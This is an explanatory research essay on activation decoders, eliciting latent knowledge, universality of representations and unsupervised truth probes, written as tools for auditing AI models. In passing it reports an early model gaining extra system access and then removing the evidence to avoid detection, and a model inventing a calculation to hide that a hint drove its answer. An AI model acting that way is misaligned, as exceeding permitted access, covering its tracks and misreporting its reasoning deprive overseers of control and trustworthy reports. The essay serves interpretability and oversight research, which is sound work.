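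Decoders would be more valuable for facts that the transcript doesn't settle, such as whether a hint caused an answer. Huang and colleagues gave their target model the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". The target usually invented a clever calculation when asked afterwards, while the decoder often reported the shortcut. But the shortcut was in every prompt, so the decoder could have reported it by recovering the prompt, without detecting whether the target used it.

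Denamganaï's test avoids this by running the target again without the hint to see if its answer changes. A linear probe could tell from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint, and a judge who read them could recover little about whether it had caused the answer. Since the activations contained this information, the problem here was the decoder.

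Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study led by Karvonen, in which researchers tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than a method that used only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe shows that this is not true of every hint, though it may be true of prompt edits in general.

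### Whether a decoder's confidence means anything

Wrong answers would matter less if decoders indicated which answers to doubt. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this with 20 secret words and four oracles, using 6,000 questions for each method and oracle. They compared several measures of confidence, including:

- **Written confidence:** The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100.
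- **Agreement:** The oracle answers the same question 20 times, and the share of the most common answer is its confidence.
- **Forced choice:** The researchers calculate how probable the oracle finds each of the 20 possible words and take the highest.

The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Target model | Correct in free text | AUC, written confidence | AUC, agreement | Correct with forced choice | AUC, forced choice |
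|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 53% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 59% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 55% | 0.96 |

The confidence scores that oracles wrote were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement among repeated answers separated them much better, so when an auditor needs a free-text answer, it is worth asking the same question 20 times.

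Forced choice gave the best results. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", and in a third to a half of these cases forced choice produced the right word. The oracle had therefore extracted more information from the activation than its free-text answers contained. But forced choice needs a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown motive doesn't have. Such a list would be even harder to write for concepts that people lack.

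Free-text answers can also be too generic to check. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study by Jakkli and colleagues in which this was true of about half of an oracle's answers on safety tasks.

Anthropic uses decoders in practice despite these weaknesses. According to Bazzani and Mossing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. Explanations of its activations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team thinks translating activations into text is proving tractable. He added that such tools form the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The test results support using decoders to suggest where to look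 and confirming their output with another source.

### Starting from a copy of the target

All three kinds of decoder start from a copy of the target model or of a closely related one, which seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' finding that models explain their own computations better than a different model does. Barez and colleagues call this idea the privileged access hypothesis and list it separately from universality.

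If all networks represented the same things in the same form, a decoder built from a different model should do as well as one built from a copy of the target. But the copy may do better because it already uses the target's coordinates, so the result is not clear evidence against universality. In the earlier example with coloured shapes, a decoder built from network B would have to learn to undo B's rotation before it could read network A, although the two networks represent the same things.

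The advantage of a copy is therefore evidence against the version of universality in which networks match without any transformation, but few researchers believe that version. To test the versions that allow a linear map, researchers would have to fit a good map between the two models, train both decoders on the same data, and see whether the copy still does better. If it did, the target might have concepts that the other model lacks, or the map might be losing information about rare concepts.

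Decoders also work on fine-tuned versions of the model they came from, as the secret-word tests show. This is useful for auditors but is weak evidence for universality, because a fine-tuned model starts from the same weights and probably keeps most of the same coordinates. Results for unrelated models are less encouraging. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* trained a decoder on the activations of a different model and concluded that the approach needs more work.

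A decoder built from an unrelated model would have an important advantage in an audit because it would not share the target's stored knowledge. If it described a hidden motive that appeared nowhere in the text, that information would be more likely to have come from the activations. Universality would make such decoders easier to build.

Readable explanations reveal little about whether networks share concepts with people. If true English descriptions were by far the best summary of an activation, reconstruction training should have moved the decoder that started with false descriptions towards true ones, but its share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The network may still have had human concepts, because false descriptions worked almost as well as true ones and training therefore put little pressure on the decoder to replace them. But the result means that a decoder could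 produce equally fluent English for a network whose concepts matched no human ones.

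## When human judgement can check a decoder

A decoder that does well on statements people can check can still be wrong about statements they can't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how this can happen, using a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault.

### The diamond and the camera

A network called the predictor receives the start of a camera recording and a plan for operating the vault's defences, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program runs many plans through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video still shows the diamond. But a plan could also produce that video by letting a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera.

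To predict the video accurately, the predictor has to represent the screen somehow. The vault's designers therefore train a decoder to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's activations. They can only train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different decoders would do equally well:

- **Direct translator:** It reports what the predictor represents. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room.
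- **Human simulator:** It works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

The two agree wherever people judge correctly. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator scores higher, because it repeats them.

Suppose there are 10,000 cases, of which people can check 9,000 (these numbers are invented). The decoders disagree on 300 of the remaining 1,000, where a screen or a fake diamond would fool a person:

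| | Correct on the checkable cases | Correct on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 9,000 of 9,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Human simulator | 9,000 of 9,000 | 700 of 1,000 |

The simulator is right on all 9,000 checked cases but wrong on 30% of the unchecked ones. A perfect score on 9,000 randomly chosen cases would normally justify 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03%, but the checkable cases are not a random sample. The same hidden trick that stops people from checking a case also makes the simulator get it wrong, so checking another 90,000 easy cases would not help.

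*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. In one example, a system learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. The labels are all correct, but the system will later receive code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training procedure does not favor any of the systems that are equally capable on the training cases, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of an honest one. If the training labels instead contain mistakes that are regular enough to learn, every fully capable system will predict the engineer's verdict.

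The first result shows only that training *may* produce a simulator, not how likely this is. Real training is biased towards certain functions, including simple ones, so the outcome depends on whether something favours the translator.

### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to do this and found a possible failure for each. The table lists four of them and a fifth from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which followed a public call for ideas.

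| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and label the results | The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss | It simulates an observer who considers every trick a person could think of |
| Prefer simple decoders | A simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor works in unfamiliar terms, translating them could be even more complicated |
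| Prefer fast decoders | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may take little work on the training cases |
| Penalise answers that are inconsistent across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | It may be easy to satisfy every consistency check that people can apply |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's activations | The simulator uses only the plan and the video | It uses the activations as a random number, to choose among stories that fit the video |

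These failures could happen, but Christiano and colleagues did not predict that they would. They rejected any method for which they could imagine a plausible failure, because they wanted one that would work however a network represented the world. Several of the failures can happen only if the predictor uses concepts that are hard to translate into human ones, which would be less likely if universality extended to people.

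### An argument from universality

The argument that universality would break the tie has three premises:

- **Counterpart:** The network has a feature that tracks the human concept, including in cases people cannot check.
- **Simple map:** A simple map, such as a linear probe, reads this feature from the activations, and keeps working in those cases.
- **No rival:** No equally simple map fits the labels on the easy cases but gives different answers on the hard ones.

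If all three hold, preferring simple decoders and having enough labels on easy cases will yield a decoder that is also right on the hard cases. For example, a linear probe for activations of 4,096 numbers has only 4,097 parameters, which is enough to read off an existing feature but far too few to build a model of human reasoning.

### Whether the network has a counterpart

The first premise is most plausible for ordinary physical things. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced systems will keep concepts like ours for things people can perceive, such as dogs and tables, but will replace our concepts in physics and mathematics with better ones and invent new concepts for special purposes. A diamond in a room falls into the first group, but it is less clear where an unspoken suspicion falls. A reader of John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), a report on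 his research into natural abstractions, objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind.

Some human concepts are also mistaken. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on "miasma", or bad air, and a network that represents viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the decoder should probably classify miasma as present, because the word corresponds to a real pattern of people falling ill together. If someone poisoned the guests, it should classify miasma as absent. So a network can have a usable counterpart to a human concept even when the theory behind the concept is wrong, but the concept's boundaries become vague.

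Wentworth's theory gives a reason to expect a predictor to distinguish the real diamond from a picture of it. In *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*, he considers a diamond with a tiny flaw. A flaw visible in one frame helps to predict every later frame that shows the same diamond. If a screen then shows a picture of the diamond without the flaw, the earlier frames no longer help to predict that detail. Representing the diamond and the picture as separate objects would therefore help prediction, and researchers might be able to detect the switch from one to the other without labels.

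This would not work if the picture were perfect. The theory also produced one summary that mixed together the diamond, the walls and the lighting, and Wentworth had not worked out how to separate them. At the end of 2025, he still described how networks represent the structure of their environment as a wide-open question.

The predictor might also never compute the fact that people want to know. Once the screen covers the camera, the video depends only on the screen, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking the diamond. A translator could still report the tampering, because the predictor would represent the screen, but the predictor's activations might not contain the diamond's location. Wentworth suggests using the predictor's knowledge of how objects move to work out what happened off camera, which would require more than reading an existing feature.

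For the vault, reporting the tampering would be enough, because the designers could reject the plan. For a language model, the same distinction matters when a question concerns something the model did not need to compute. An honest decoder should then report that there is no answer, but existing decoders do this poorly.

### Whether a simple map keeps working

A probe can be accurate on the cases people labelled and still fail on others, even if the network has the right concept. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested directions that separate factual from non-factual answers and found that they could change greatly during a conversation, such as one about chakras. A probe trained on short prompts might therefore fail late in a long conversation, where people would also find its output harder to check.

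Universality does not guarantee that a decoder will work in situations where it hasn't been checked. Most comparisons between networks use short, ordinary inputs, and two networks could match closely on those but both change in the same way in other situations. To support the claim that the decoder still works there, researchers would have to label some cases from each kind of situation in which they planned to use it.

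### "What a person would believe" as a concept

There is a more serious objection to the premise that there is no rival. The concept "what a person would believe" is useful in a network that predicts what people do. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a forum post, gives the example of trees. A sufficiently good fake can fool a person, so "what a person would call a tree" is different from "tree". The first concept is more useful for predicting what people write, because people write what they believe.

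In the vault example, the network could have one direction for "the diamond is in the room" and another for "a person would think the diamond is in the room". A probe for either has the same 4,097 adjustable numbers. Training then doesn't need to build a human simulator from scratch, because the network already computes what a person would think, so a preference for simplicity no longer favours the translator.

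Universality does not help, and may make matters worse, because if capable networks all learn whatever concepts are useful, they should all learn this one. Friedl and colleagues' theorem also suggests that universality does not help. The tie remains even under the theorem's assumption that the system and its developers describe the world with exactly the same variables, which is about as much agreement on concepts as anyone could hope for.

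One reply is to train the decoder on cases where someone's belief was false. People often find out that someone was fooled, for example by a magic trick, a fraud or a staged photograph. Labels that record what really happened rule out a decoder that outputs what a naive onlooker would believe, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a decoder that outputs what a very well-informed person would believe could still fit them.

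But that rival seems much less natural. Text is full of ordinary people's mistakes, so a network benefits from representing an ordinary onlooker's beliefs. It benefits less from a ready-made feature for the beliefs of someone who has considered every trick known to humanity, especially since such a person would almost always be right. If no such feature exists, a simple probe cannot read it, and the translator regains some of its advantage. This is a guess about what networks learn, and nobody has tested it on a case that experts could not judge.

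Another reply is that researchers can tell the two features apart by examining how they connect to the rest of the network. The feature for the diamond should depend on what the thief does and affect the predicted reading of a scale under the diamond. The feature for a person's belief should depend on what the person can see and affect the network's prediction of what the person will say. Christiano and colleagues accept that this might work for such neurons. They are more worried about concepts that correspond to very complicated functions of the activations, because a decoder can then invent the structure people are looking for.

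So universality alone does not rule out the simulator, but it could make the simulator easier to detect. If both concepts are simple features, researchers can find them, compare them and look for inputs where they differ.

The forum post is less optimistic about very capable systems, because it expects their concepts to move further from human ones. One reader replied that systems acting in the world would have to learn what trees really are if people rewarded them for cutting down the right ones. The post's author answered that a convincing papier-mâché tree would earn the same reward. Experience in the world therefore helps a system learn what trees are only if it eventually reveals which ones are fake.

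### Extending a concept from a finite set of labels

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could safely extend human concepts from a limited set of labelled cases. They call such a method automated ontology identification (an ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world). They require that the method never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people could not label.

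The argument is that these modest guarantees imply something implausible, namely that a finite set of easy labels would settle every hard case. Each new "yes" is certain to be correct, so it can join the labelled cases, and the method can run again on the larger set. In the invented example, at most 1,000 rounds would find every true "yes" among the unchecked cases, and everything left over would be a "no".

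Some hard cases seem to depend on what people care about. Suppose surgery turned every molecule in a dog into its mirror image. Its organs would look normal, but it would starve because it could not live on any existing food. Most people would not call that dog healthy, whereas a mirror-image diamond would still be a diamond for every purpose its owner had. A method that gets both cases right seems to need information about human values, but the labels covered only plain facts. By this argument, there is probably no such method.

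This argument is not a proof, as its proponents acknowledge, and its conclusion seems too strong. The method can continue to the end only if every round finds another case, which is a much larger assumption than that one round does. A method could instead extend a concept a useful distance and then stop, or return "unclear" when a case is ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to "narrow elicitation", where the answer would be obvious to anyone who understood what had happened. A screen in front of the camera is such a case, even if nobody can see the screen.

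Universality suggests that the missing information could also come from the network itself. A network trained on human text might already represent which facts about a dog matter to its owner. The labels would then only have to identify the right concept, without containing everything needed to apply it. But they would still have to distinguish that concept from similar ones, so the problem of rivals would remain.

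### Searching for truth without labels

People's labels make the simulator attractive, so another approach uses no labels. It examines the network's internal representations, because a model's output can differ from what it represents internally. The blogger aizi gives the extreme example of a chatbot that writes, in Danish, that it does not speak Danish.

Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. As *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes it, the researcher writes each statement in an affirmative and a negative form, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals". A probe reads the activations for both and gives each a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises the average of

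[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, as they should for opposite statements. The second term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The final score for the statement is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but so do many other properties. Suppose the prompt mentions a character called Alice, and the probe outputs 1 when Alice agrees with a statement and 0 when she disagrees. The loss is exactly zero, even if Alice is always wrong. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary yes-or-no properties can achieve zero CCS loss. In their experiments, when they added Alice's opinion to texts, probes that should have detected the texts' sentiment often detected her opinion instead.

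The search removes the pressure to copy human labels, but consistency under negation cannot distinguish truth from what a person would believe, because both are equally consistent. Universality would not resolve this ambiguity either, because it gives no reason to expect truth to be the most prominent consistent feature.

Later work has also found practical problems. In the study of long conversations, 30 of 100 CCS runs failed to reach 90% accuracy even on generic questions, and the directions from the successful runs were still vulnerable to changes during a conversation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which reworks CCS to make it easier to understand and apply, cites Farquhar and colleagues' critique and a study showing that truth directions depend on context.

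*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) takes a different approach. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from each other. Its accuracy was much higher than that of CCS:

| Test | CCS | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 63% | 91% |
| Alpaca (which of two responses is better) | 53% | 68% |

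The comparison favored CCS by using its best layer and the better of its two possible directions, since CCS finds a line but cannot determine which end means "true". The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant here because a decoder that repeated common beliefs would do badly on it. But experts have written about the answers to those questions, so the model could have learned what experts believe. The Alpaca test measures agreement with human preferences, so a human simulator would also do well on it.

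Unsupervised search is therefore still useful for getting a model's answers to questions that people have not labelled. It has not solved the problem of choosing between truth and belief, and a higher score on tests with human answers cannot show that it has.

### What each version of universality would allow

Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, both of which concern only what networks share with each other. Whether people can check a decoder also depends on what networks share with people, so the table includes two more versions.

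| If this is true | Researchers could | They would still have to |
|---|---|---|
| Networks share algorithms or recurring patterns, but encode them differently | Reuse methods, and know what to look for in a new network | Build and test a new decoder for each network |
| Networks' representations match after a simple map | Reuse one network's decoder on another | Test the map on rare concepts, and accept that the old decoder's errors come with it |
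| Networks and people share broad categories | Check a decoder's claims about themes and kinds of object | Treat its claims about details, motives and plans separately |
| Networks and people share the particular concept in question, and a simple map reads it in easy and hard cases alike | Trust the decoder beyond the cases people can check, if no rival concept fits the same labels | Rule out the rivals, such as what a person would believe |

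A result that supports one row is little evidence for the next. For example, a perfect linear map between two language models would make decoders easier to produce, but if the original decoder was a human simulator, the copy would be one too.

Successful reuse of a decoder on other predictors can even be a warning sign. A human simulator for the vault needs only the plan and the predicted video, so it works with almost any predictor. A translator depends on details of one predictor's activations, and normally fails on another predictor without a map between the two sets of activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising decoders that work with many predictors, though a simulator could get round this by recognising the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers for the others. If universality is true, translators also transfer easily, so ease of transfer would not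 distinguish them from simulators.

### Agreement between several decoders

Another way to use universality would be to build decoders for several networks and trust an answer if they all agree. This works well only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of five decoders is wrong in 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, all five are wrong in 0.001% of cases. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a mistake in the training labels that all five decoders learned, all five are wrong in about 8% of cases.

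Real decoders could share errors for many reasons. The networks may have learned from the same websites, and people with the same misconceptions may have labelled the training examples. Anthropic's decoders learned to write explanations from another Claude model's guesses, so several decoders built that way could all share its tendencies. If universality is true, the networks may also share the concept of what a person would believe. Five human simulators would then agree on every case, including the 300 they got wrong.

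Agreement between decoders would be better evidence if they came from networks trained on different data, used different training methods and were labelled by different people. Even then, it would mainly rule out accidental errors.

Disagreement between decoders is more useful. Christiano and colleagues suggest training several decoders in different ways and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. If all the decoders do well on easy cases, one that fails on hard cases is probably giving the answer a person would expect. A report of something a person would have missed therefore deserves attention, even if only a minority of decoders make it. In the invented example, this method would flag the 300 cases even if no one knew in advance which decoder was right. It fails if no decoder reports the problem, or if training rewards decoders for disagreeing or raising alarms.

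### Checks that do not need universality

Researchers can also test a decoder's statements by their consequences, whether or not different networks share concepts.

Researchers can also check a decoder by causal intervention. If the decoder indicates that the predictor represents a screen in front of the camera, they can remove the corresponding feature from the activations and see what changes. Without that feature, the predicted video should show the empty room. If the feature represented a person's belief, removing it should change the guard's predicted words but not the predicted video. This test can distinguish the two concepts without a label for the hard case. It is less conclusive when the removal damages other features, or when almost any change in the activations would alter the output.

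Researchers can train a model whose output is misleading but whose representations they know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still found the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between prompts with and without "Bob", and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

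This is some of the most direct evidence that a simple map fitted on easy cases can work on hard ones. The fall from 89% to 75% shows that success on the easy cases overstates success on the hard ones. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions, and the errors followed a simple rule linked to a single word. A network that had learned to mislead people without such training might not represent the truth in a form that is so easy to extract.

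**Prediction of behaviour.** A decoder's statement about a plan should help to predict what the model does next. Researchers can write down one prediction based on that statement and another based on the transcript alone, then run the model and see which is more accurate. So far, the predictions based on decoders have not always been better. The check also works only for statements with consequences that people can eventually observe. In the vault example, someone could record the decoder's answer and open the door a month later to check it.

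Some answers that nobody can check now will also become checkable later. The forum post about trees repeats a suggestion by Collin Burns that correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge could in principle identify the direct translator. Such an answer can separate the direct translator from a human simulator only if people did not expect it, because the simulator would also give the answer people expect. For example, a proof of a conjecture that most mathematicians already expect to be true is a poor test.
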